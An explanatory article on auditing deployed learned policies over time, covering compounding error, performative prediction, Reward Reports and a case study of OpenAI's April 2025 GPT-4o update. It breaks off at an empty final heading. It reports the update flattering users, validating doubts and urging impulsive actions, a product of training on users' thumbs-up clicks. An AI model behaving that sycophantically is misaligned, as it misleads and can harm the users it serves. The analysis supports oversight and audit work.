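# Auditing the behaviour of deployed learned policies over repeated interaction

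## What a learned policy is, and why one test can miss what it does over time

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer system acquired through training, rather than one a programmer wrote by hand. Such a rule can choose a chatbot's next reply, a video app's next clip, or a driverless car's next movement of the wheel. Pricing programs and software agents (programs that use other software to carry out a task over many steps) also use learned policies. Before release, developers usually test a system by giving it a fixed set of inputs and grading the results. Auditors of a deployed policy instead examine the system over weeks or months as people use it, and compare its behaviour with stated criteria.

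The jobs differ because a policy in use changes its own surroundings. A reply affects what the user types next, and the clips recommended tonight affect what the viewer is willing to watch tomorrow. The system soon responds to situations that it helped create and that no tester wrote down. An *interaction effect* is a result of this repeated exchange that no single output shows. A *one-off evaluation*, a test at one moment on inputs fixed in advance, can miss such an effect even when the testers did everything right.

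### Actions, rewards and horizons

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. An *action* is whatever the system does at one step. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, based for example on a user's thumbs-up or the minutes someone spent watching. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count, which is one for a feed tuned to the next click and may be thousands for a feed tuned to a subscriber's month.

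Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard notation. At each step t the system receives an observation o_t, and the history so far is the list (o_0, …, o_t). A policy π is then a function

π : H → Δ(A)

where H is the set of possible histories, A the set of possible actions, and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over those actions. Given a history, the policy returns a probability for every action, and the system draws one. Training searches for a policy that makes the total reward r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^T r_T as large as possible. T is the horizon. The discount γ is at most 1, and anything below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

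For a chatbot, the history is as much of the conversation as the model can take in at once, and the action is its reply. A model that stops learning at release is still a policy, and its behaviour can still change because it responds differently to different histories.

### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops between a system and its surroundings. For example, a student might write school essays with a chatbot's help.

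*Control feedback* is the policy's reaction to what it observes. For example, when the student complains that the introduction is dull, the policy writes a livelier draft. It does so by applying the same rule to a history that now includes the complaint.

*Behaviour feedback* changes the rule. The student gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot praises a draft, and many other students do the same. The developer trains the next version on those clicks, so the new version praises drafts more.

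*Exogenous feedback* passes through parts of the world that the system's specification leaves out. For example, if teachers stop setting essays as homework after a year or two, students will bring the chatbot other requests, but its observations and rewards never represented the teachers' decision. A designer could in principle include the teachers in the specification, but this would require very rich observations and a very long horizon. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that some exogenous feedback always remains in practice, and they recommend documentation that the developer keeps revising.

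The feedback loops run at different speeds, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. One long conversation is enough to show control feedback. The auditor has to compare versions of the system to detect behaviour feedback, and may need data on people who never used the system to detect exogenous feedback.

### One policy, two averages

Write ℓ(s, π) for the error of policy π in situation s: 1 for a wrong action, 0 for a right one. A one-off evaluation estimates

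L_test(π) = average of ℓ(s, π) over situations s from D

where D is a distribution that the testers chose. What users meet is

L_use(π) = average of ℓ(s, π) over situations s from d_π

where d_π is the distribution of situations that come up when π itself acts for T steps. The policy appears twice in the second formula, once as the thing under test and once as a cause of the test questions. Adding inputs to D makes the first number more precise without bringing it any nearer to the second. And since nobody can write down in full how the surroundings will respond, the only way to sample from d_π is to run the policy, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011).

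### How small errors compound

The classic result on how far apart the two averages can be comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from errors can grow with the square of the horizon.

Suppose a car learns to steer by copying a careful human driver. The recordings show the road from the middle of the lane, because careful drivers stay there. When tested on those recordings, the learned policy errs at a rate of e per step. In use, one error puts the car near the verge. The recordings don't cover that position, so the test score doesn't show what the policy will do there.

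To derive the bound, let each step have a loss between 0 and 1. The policy errs at an average rate e over T steps, so the chance that it leaves the expert's path at some point is at most eT. Once it has left, each step has a loss of at most 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two gives an extra loss of at most eT × T = eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If errors did not lead the policy into new situations, the expected number of errors would be eT, or 0.1.

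The figure of 10 is a worst case, in which all the error falls on the first step, as a 10% chance of a mistake that causes a mistake at every later step. Ross and colleagues also give the formula for a milder case, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. With the same e and T, that formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, still 47 times as many as one would expect from the test score.

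The extra cost is smaller when an expert could recover quickly from a mistake. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When e is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTe. If a good driver could bring a car back to its lane within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, therefore lets the learned policy drive, asks the expert what the right action would have been at each point, and adds those answers to the training data, which in effect replaces D with d_π.

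Later theory found conditions under which error grows more slowly than this, and others under which it can grow faster. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) attributes the quadratic growth partly to how the learner is trained. Growth is linear if the learner minimises logarithmic loss (a penalty on the probability it gave to the expert's action), the expert is deterministic, and the same rule applies at every step. If the total reward also has a fixed cap, error does not grow with the horizon. These guarantees assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, error can grow exponentially with the horizon under a broad class of imitation methods, however long the demonstrations are.

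Language models show something similar. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, so that the task didn't test knowledge or planning. They then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

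The problem persists in realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Recovery depended on the task and on how much information the environment gave the agent, which is close to what u represents. Coding agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway because their environment gave them rich feedback.

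Success rates on long tasks can be lower or higher than independent errors would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports one model that succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, where independent errors would predict about 33%. Across all ten models in the study, the average fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% predicted by the same calculation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding only as a baseline for comparison. It discusses a simulated vending business in which capable models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. An average error rate does not describe either the profitable runs or the runs that got stuck.

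### When the model changes its own data

In imitation learning, the policy reaches unfamiliar situations, but the rules of its environment stay the same. By contrast, *performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they predict. The paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the bank's records will later support a forecast that its own pricing helped make true.

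Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss on one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with D(θ), the data that result once the model with parameters θ is in use. The quantity of interest becomes the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Developers cannot measure a model's performative risk before anyone deploys it. Instead, they retrain repeatedly. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, and fit a new model to that data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

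Repeated retraining can settle on a model that doesn't have the lowest error once deployed, as a biased coin shows. Each toss has a label x, either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the strength of the label's direct effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The model predicts ½ + θx and is scored by squared error. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted to data from before any deployment has θ = 0.2, so for x = +1 it predicts heads with probability 0.70. Deploying it raises the true chance to 0.74. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the prediction and the true chance are both 0.75. But the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third, where the model predicts 0.83 and the true chance is only 0.77. The exaggerated prediction has a lower expected error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore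 easier to predict.

The first model's average squared error falls from 0.210 on the old data to 0.194 in use. This is awkward for an auditor, because a team that monitored only this error would record a success, even though the whole gain came from the model's influence on the coin. The improvement would look less welcome if the model were influencing a borrower instead of a coin.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model's parameters θ. The data's sensitivity to θ must be below c/b, where c is the minimum curvature of the loss and b is a limit on how fast its slope can change. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less, the retrained model flips between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts are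 somewhat similar, because drivers jam the road that the forecast recommends.

Large platforms strongly influence the outcomes they predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies strong influence using the example of video watch time. In this example, a video's actual watch time is the sum of a stable part, perhaps its quality, and β times its predicted watch time, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Here β is the strength of the influence. Hardt proves that, however strong the influence is, retraining converges if the penalty on large predictions is large enough, and that the final predictions are proportional to the stable part.

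That is reassuring as long as β is the same for every video. Hardt also works out the case where β varies. Without a penalty, the stable prediction is then the stable part divided by (1 − β). For two videos of equal quality 1, with β at 0.2 and 0.8, retraining converges to predictions of 1.25 and 5, so the video that responds better to promotion gets a prediction four times as high.

### A feed in which every video passes

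In a hypothetical example, a video feed shows a new user 5% sad videos, all of which the platform's rules permit. The user lingers over them a little, and after each session the ranking rule multiplies the odds of a sad video by 1.2. The odds start at 1 to 19, or about 0.053, and after n sessions they are 0.053 × 1.2^n. The share of sad videos is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Sessions | Odds of a sad video | Share of sad videos |
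|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.063 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 17 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 20 | 2.02 | 67% |

A reviewer who checks the videos one at a time finds nothing wrong, either at the start or after twenty sessions. In the notation above, ℓ is 0 for every video, so L_test and L_use are both zero. The problem is in the mix of videos, and the reviewer scores each video separately, so better sampling would not help.

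An auditor who opens a fresh account and scrolls through one session does little better. If a session has 50 videos, the expected number of sad ones goes from 2.5 to 3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After twenty sessions the expected number is 33. To find the drift, the auditor has to keep the account, behave as the user would, and count the sad videos. The drift doesn't require retraining, because a frozen ranking rule that takes viewing history as its input can produce the whole table through control feedback. The constant factor of 1.2 is the invented part. A real feed might level off or deliberately mix in other material, and only measurement can show which it does.

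### Harm that accumulates and harm that appears late

The feed is an example of cumulative harm, in which each step looks harmless but the repetition does damage. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "compositional" harm and distinguishes it from "emergent", or late-appearing, harm, in which the bad behaviour surfaces only after several turns. The paper cites experiments in which chatbots expressed selfhood, emotion or a relationship with the user disproportionately often later in conversations.

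Which test is worth running depends on whether the harm accumulates or appears late. A short test picks up a small amount of a cumulative harm, and an auditor who has a measure of the total harm and a threshold for it can extend the test until the harm is visible. If the harm appears only after the test would end, repeating the test does not help. For example, if a chatbot's behaviour changes at turn 30, even a million ten-turn conversations will not show the change.

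A software agent can develop problems late in a long task, when its software compresses the record of earlier steps to save space. *The Horizon Gap* describes research in which this compression could erase safety instructions given at the start of the task because they were not relevant to the immediate work. A test that ends before the first compression cannot show how an agent behaves after losing those instructions.

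A failure that appears late in a run may have begun early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed agent runs back to their first fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible failure was two thirds of the run. A language model did the tracing, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, an auditor who looks only at the moment of failure will probably miss the fault that led to it.

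Even a long test of the right kind records only what the system did, but some harms are effects on people. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that it changed anyone's decision. Showing that requires evidence about users from surveys, experiments or long-term studies.

### What an auditor can reach

An audit examines a system against stated criteria, using evidence that someone other than its builder can check. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool produced false alarms more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending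 in every group. The two sides had chosen different criteria for fairness, so more data would not have settled the argument.

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines three levels. An investigator with *black-box* access can see only the system's inputs, outputs and external behaviour. *Grey-box* access adds deployment records, such as usage logs, the instructions in force and traces of an agent's actions, but not the model's internals. *White-box* access covers those internals, including the trained weights, the training data and the training process.

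For studying behaviour over time, logs can be more useful than white-box access. An engineer with the weights can rerun the policy but cannot recover from them how its users respond, whereas the logs are a direct sample from d_π. An outsider with neither must build a sample by keeping accounts open and using them, which is slow, but the company has not selected the evidence. Vadlamani and colleagues note that no single party sees everything, since internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests never produced.

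Regulators' level of access is less clear. Vadlamani and colleagues classify them as having grey- or white-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. Access presumably depends on whether the law lets the regulator demand the logs and whether anyone kept them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns that an assessment at a single point in time can quickly become outdated because companies keep changing their models, products and uses. An auditor who has full access for one week and cannot return can examine that week's policy thoroughly and still have no evidence about what the next update does.

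## Reward Reports: documentation that is updated as a system changes

An auditor who returns after an update needs to know what the system was like before, what the operator changed, and why. AI developers already publish two kinds of document that might help. A *datasheet* describes a dataset, including who collected it and when. A *model card* describes a trained model, including its architecture and test results. But developers write these documents when they create the dataset or the model. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* points out that the documents are then not updated, even as the model becomes part of a system that keeps changing.

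*Reward Reports* are the fullest attempt to keep documentation current as a system changes. Gilbert and colleagues proposed them in 2022 and revised the proposal in 2023. The operator starts a Reward Report before release and revises it for as long as the system is in use. The report is named after the reward function because it centres on what the system optimises for. The format suits any system that its operator keeps retraining or adjusting on new data, including systems built without reinforcement learning.

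### Why new model cards are not enough

Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why issuing a new model card with every version of a system would not be enough.

The effects of a system keep changing after release, and an update can undo earlier work to limit harm. A model card covers one version of a model, so a series of cards contains nothing about what happened between versions. The hypothetical video feed described earlier drifted without a new version, so nothing would have prompted its developer to write a new card.

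Model cards leave out the designers' reasoning, such as why they chose a particular learning method and what evidence would prove them wrong. An auditor who finds a change in behaviour needs to know whether the operator expected it.

Many customers use a model only through a fixed interface that their software calls. The operator can replace the model without changing the interface, so customers may not know which model card describes the model they are using.

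A developer could supply the missing reasoning by adding a few questions to the model card, so the main reason for a separate document is what happens between versions. Gilbert and colleagues would keep model cards, and their template refers to them for the details of fixed tests.

### What a report contains

| Part | What the operator records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them |
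| Optimization intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, the oversight metrics and the known failure modes |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, and how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | The reward formula, what the system observes, and how the operator collects data and retrains |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, how well they predict real use, and the standards the system must meet |
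| System maintenance | The schedule for revisions, the update triggers and the changelog |

*Oversight metrics* are quantities that the operator watches but keeps out of the reward. They matter because training pushes a policy to raise its reward in any way it can, including ways the designers did not intend, and the reward then stops being good evidence of success. Oversight metrics can also cover effects on people. The example report on DeepMind's game-playing programs, which trained only to win, lists the world rankings of their human opponents. One opponent, the Go player Fan Hui, credited playing against AlphaGo with his rise from about 600th to 300th in three months.

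Under *known failure modes*, the operator describes earlier cases in which similar systems scored well but defeated their purpose, and explains how the new system avoids this. Under *evaluation validity*, the operator addresses the gap between L_test and L_use by explaining how far the tests before release support conclusions about the system in use, and whether anything unexpected has happened since.

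The maintenance part turns these entries into commitments. The *reporting cadence* is the schedule for revising the report. *Update triggers* are events or measured thresholds that call for an earlier revision, such as a demand from a group with the power to order an audit. The *changelog* is a dated record of what the operator changed, why, and what people then observed. Gilbert and colleagues regard it as the main difference between Reward Reports and other machine learning documentation.

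### A hypothetical changelog

To show how the parts work together, Gilbert and colleagues invented a deployment of Project Flow, a real research tool for simulating traffic. In the example, a learned policy manages traffic at a freeway exit in Oakland, California, by recommending lanes and speeds to self-driving cars. Its reward at each moment is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h_i, 0)

where v is the overall speed of the traffic in metres per second and h_i is the gap, in seconds, between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. The target speed is 25 metres per second, or about 55 miles per hour.

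An outsider with this formula can examine the trade-offs before any car moves. The policy loses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points when a car follows half a second behind another vehicle. It loses the same amount if the traffic as a whole slows by 0.05 metres per second, which no driver would notice. The formula therefore penalises tailgating very little. It also does not account for where vehicles go if they avoid the exit.

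The system starts operating in January 2021. The state transport department, Caltrans, agrees to meet officials from Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. In February, the policy performs worse on the road than in simulation, so the engineers lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain it. On 1 April, Caltrans reports that the policy is holding back diesel vehicles. The officials add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but change nothing else, because accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased. In May, the new metrics show a marked fall in diesel traffic at the exit.

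In June, residents of nearby Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. The cities call an emergency meeting, and Caltrans officials work out from the changelog that the policy has been pushing these vehicles off the freeway. The harm falls outside the 800 metres that the policy manages. In Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of the white paper that first proposed Reward Reports, Lambert describes the general risk that a system can shift burdens onto others, depending on the horizon its designers choose.

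An auditor would want the dates most. They show that the officials knew about the diesel problem ten weeks before the emergency meeting, and the auditor could ask why they waited. But the case is invented, so it can only show how the format is meant to work. It also has an error in its dates. The part on failure modes dates the first record of the diesel problem to the February entry, but the changelog has it in April. A busy operator would presumably make more mistakes like this than someone writing an example to demonstrate the format.

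### BlenderBot 3: a real system with many blanks

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and planned to improve it with user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for the chatbot from Meta's published papers and model card, with help from the BlenderBot team.

The report is strongest on testing. Before release, paid crowdworkers each held a 15-message conversation with the chatbot. For its largest version, 46.4% rated it knowledgeable, compared with 22.9% for BlenderBot 2. After release, users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They reacted positively to 4% of the largest version's messages, and flagged 1.15% as off-topic and 1.1% as nonsensical or incorrect.

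The entry on evaluation validity gives good reasons to distrust both sets of numbers. Real conversations often run well past 15 messages, so the crowdworkers may have seen only a small part of how the chatbot behaves. Users may click to give feedback only when a reply is unusually good or bad, so the chatbot could be much worse than the low rate of complaints suggests. Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback, so gaps in the clicks could carry over to the next model.

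Crowdworkers were also an imperfect substitute for users. When they rated a sample of real conversations, they agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of users' dislikes, but often for different reasons. With the smallest version of the chatbot, crowdworkers were more likely to call a disliked reply off-topic, while users were more likely to call it rude. An auditor who relied on paid raters might therefore conclude that the chatbot was going off topic when its users found it rude.

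The other parts are less detailed. The entry on how the developers measure rewards and observations is blank. One oversight metric is the share of messages on unsafe topics, but the implementation part describes the reward as minimising safety risk. If Meta optimised the chatbot against the same safety classifier that it used for oversight, that metric would be much less independent. Users who objected to the chatbot's behaviour had no formal way to contest it beyond voting messages down, sending feedback, or raising the matter on the project's GitHub page, where response times varied widely.

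Most of the missing information is in the maintenance section. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt it to do so. The report contains only a guess that a revision might follow a major scandal like the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into posting offensive messages. The changelog records no updates to BlenderBot 3 as of January 2023.

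An auditor could still have used this report a year later. The crowdworker test is specific enough to repeat on a new version, and the rates of likes and flags are a baseline for comparison if Meta released the later figures. The auditor could also have checked whether Meta retrained the model as planned. But nobody could have shown that Meta retrained it too late or should have taken it offline, because Meta had not committed to a date or a threshold.

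### MovieLens: a long history that misses the feedback

MovieLens is a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Unlike BlenderBot's, its Reward Report includes a changelog, which has 13 entries from August 1997 to March 2015 and gives reasons and figures for some of the changes. For example, new users once had to rate at least 15 films before they got any recommendations. This took them 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% never finished, so in November 2014 the researchers replaced this requirement with a choice between groups of films.

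The reward is also clear. The site orders films by

0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(recent popularity)

where each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Popularity entered the formula only with the November 2014 version. That is a change to the reward itself, yet the changelog entry for that version omits it. A reader has to find it in the part on optimization intent.

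Gilbert and colleagues compiled this changelog afterwards, from a history of MovieLens published in 2015. It shows that a good record is possible, but not that operators will maintain one.

Almost 18 years of MovieLens records cannot show whether the system changed its users' taste in films, which is the first question an auditor of interaction effects would ask. Even a perfect changelog would not have answered it. The system plans only one step ahead, and it stores the time when someone enters a rating, which may be long after they watched the film. According to the report, changes in taste are more likely to come from outside than from the site, but the data are too coarse to detect the site's influence.

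### Who checks the report?

The operator writes the report, chooses the metrics and decides what counts as a trigger. The template does not require anyone else to verify the result. In the MovieLens report, the triggers are a "large change" in the oversight metrics or dissatisfaction among "many users", and the researchers who run the site judge whether either has occurred.

Gilbert and colleagues' partial answer is a group with the power to demand an audit. In the Project Flow example, Oakland and Berkeley can contest the system's performance every six weeks because Caltrans agreed to let them. A template can't give the same power to the users of a private company's chatbot. It would have to come from a law or a contract.

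Outsiders could also write the reports. In the Hugging Face article, Lambert argues that many of the most influential systems belong to private companies that face little regulation, so the burden of documenting them falls on the public. The changelog he describes would record designers' changes and any harmful or unexpected behaviour that users notice. The BlenderBot report is a fair test of this approach under favourable conditions, because Meta's team helped. Even so, the writers could not fill in the retraining schedule.

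Effects that nobody has noticed are harder to document. Gilbert and colleagues rely on regular revision to catch them. This works in the Project Flow example because residents complain to the right office and an official connects their complaints with the policy. A slow effect on users' moods might never lead to a complaint that anyone traces back to a chatbot. Finding such an effect would require a study of users, and a Reward Report can at most commit the operator to running one.

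These objections limit what a report can prove, but a written commitment still has value. If an operator has promised to re-evaluate a chatbot once 2% of its messages draw complaints, an auditor with the logs can find out whether it did.

Reward Reports depend on operators keeping them up to date, and it is not known whether operators would do so. In January 2026 the project website of Gilbert and colleagues had links to the paper, the white paper and a GitHub repository, and a notice seeking interns. It listed no reports or revision dates, so visitors could not tell from it whether anyone had updated a report since the paper came out.

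### What AI companies publish now

The large AI companies instead usually publish a model card with each new model, or a *system card*, a longer document that also covers the safeguards around the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed the documentation for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and found large differences in scope and depth. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests for deception and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most of the topics the review highlights, such as training data, refusal behaviour and attacks by outside testers, are ones a developer can examine before release. Across 100 model cards, technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones were often present less than half the time.

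Developers can be late in publishing even the documentation due at launch. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Google took so long to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether the company was keeping its public commitments.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available measure of how much companies disclose after release. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score fell to 41, from 58 the year before. Stricter marking may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The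 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Companies scored poorly on what happens once people use their models, averaging 43% for post-deployment monitoring, 29% for impact and 25% for usage data. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Without such figures, an outsider who learns of 50 harmful conversations cannot tell whether they occurred among a thousand conversations or a billion.

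IBM scored 100% on the seven indicators for post-deployment monitoring, which include a reward scheme for people who find flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, the reporting of security and misuse incidents, and a way for users to send feedback. These are useful ways for evidence to reach the company or the public, but a company could get the same score without ever measuring whether its model behaved differently after six months of use.

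All 13 companies published a changelog, which is in keeping with the central idea of Reward Reports, but the indicator requires only that a changelog exist. A list of versions and new features, such as OpenAI's release notes for GPT-4o, would count, whereas Gilbert and colleagues also want the reason for each change and what people observed afterwards. Six of the companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which can make it hard for a customer to match a changelog entry to the model in use.

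Some developers do publish information after release. Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic with leading on usage data, because it published findings from a million conversations with its model Claude. They also cite OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card on sensitive conversations, which disclosed information about effects on users' mental health after release. This addendum is close to what the maintenance part of a Reward Report calls for, although OpenAI chose the subject and the timing. *Silent Updates* (2026) calls the wider problem the "post-deployment disclosure gap".

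Automation could remove some of the work of updating documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that the software used to build and release a system should also generate its system card. Each new version would add a dated entry with the reason for the change and the difference in test results, and risk teams could search for out-of-date cards. This would probably record the operator's own changes better than forms filled in by hand. It would not, by itself, record changes in the users. If the model and its settings stayed the same while users had longer conversations with it or became more dependent on it, the card would change only if someone noticed and filed a report.

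## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without announcing the change. The new version flattered its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Most of what outsiders know comes from two OpenAI documents: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first explanation, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a much fuller one dated 2 May 2025.

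Sycophancy can be as simple as agreeing with a user's factual error. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models affect novices, gives the example of a model that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user believes it. The April update went further and, according to OpenAI, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### From rollout to rollback

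The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

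Many users therefore had the faulty model for three days or more. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### How several good changes made a bad model

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model.

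The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user presents a weak business plan, and the model can reply honestly or with flattery. The primary reward scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

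honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once w exceeds 0.375. Suppose that w starts at zero and two separate changes each raise it by 0.2. The honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, by 0.72 to 0.58, but the flattering reply scores higher after both, by 0.66 to 0.64. An engineer who tests the changes one at a time will therefore approve both.

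Training can then turn a slight preference into frequent behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical study of training on human feedback, describes a simple selection method in which a model drafts N replies and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward. For example, if one draft in ten is flattering and flattering drafts always get the highest reward, users get flattery 10% of the time when N is 1, and 1 − 0.9^16, or 81% of the time, when N is 16.

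OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it because neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one by one.

### What the checks before release measured

The update did well on OpenAI's *offline evaluations* (tests on fixed datasets), which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

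*Expert spot checks* came closest to catching the fault. Experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against the update's good scores and chose to launch.

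*Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI does not give the results for this update, which presumably passed. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan is not malicious, and an over-enthusiastic answer contains nothing that would fail these tests.

The last check was a small *A/B test*, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for going ahead. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that reuses the title of OpenAI's own post, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its experts.

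### Why the A/B test favoured flattery

The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. But the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Successful training on such ratings improves them whether the replies become more helpful or only more flattering. Gilbert and colleagues advise keeping oversight metrics out of the reward to prevent this problem.

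Users can rate a reply seconds after reading it, but the harm from bad advice may take months to appear. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, quotes someone who was "deeply convinced" by the chatbot's flattery that a project would succeed. That person might well have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up at the time. A longer A/B test would not have helped unless it also recorded how the project turned out.

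In the same study, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and a mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming style. About 1.3% described a loss of trust, because praise from a chatbot that praises everything means little. An average approval score combines these reactions into one number.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would make the reward reflect a longer period, but users can still be satisfied with bad advice.

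### Which promises OpenAI kept

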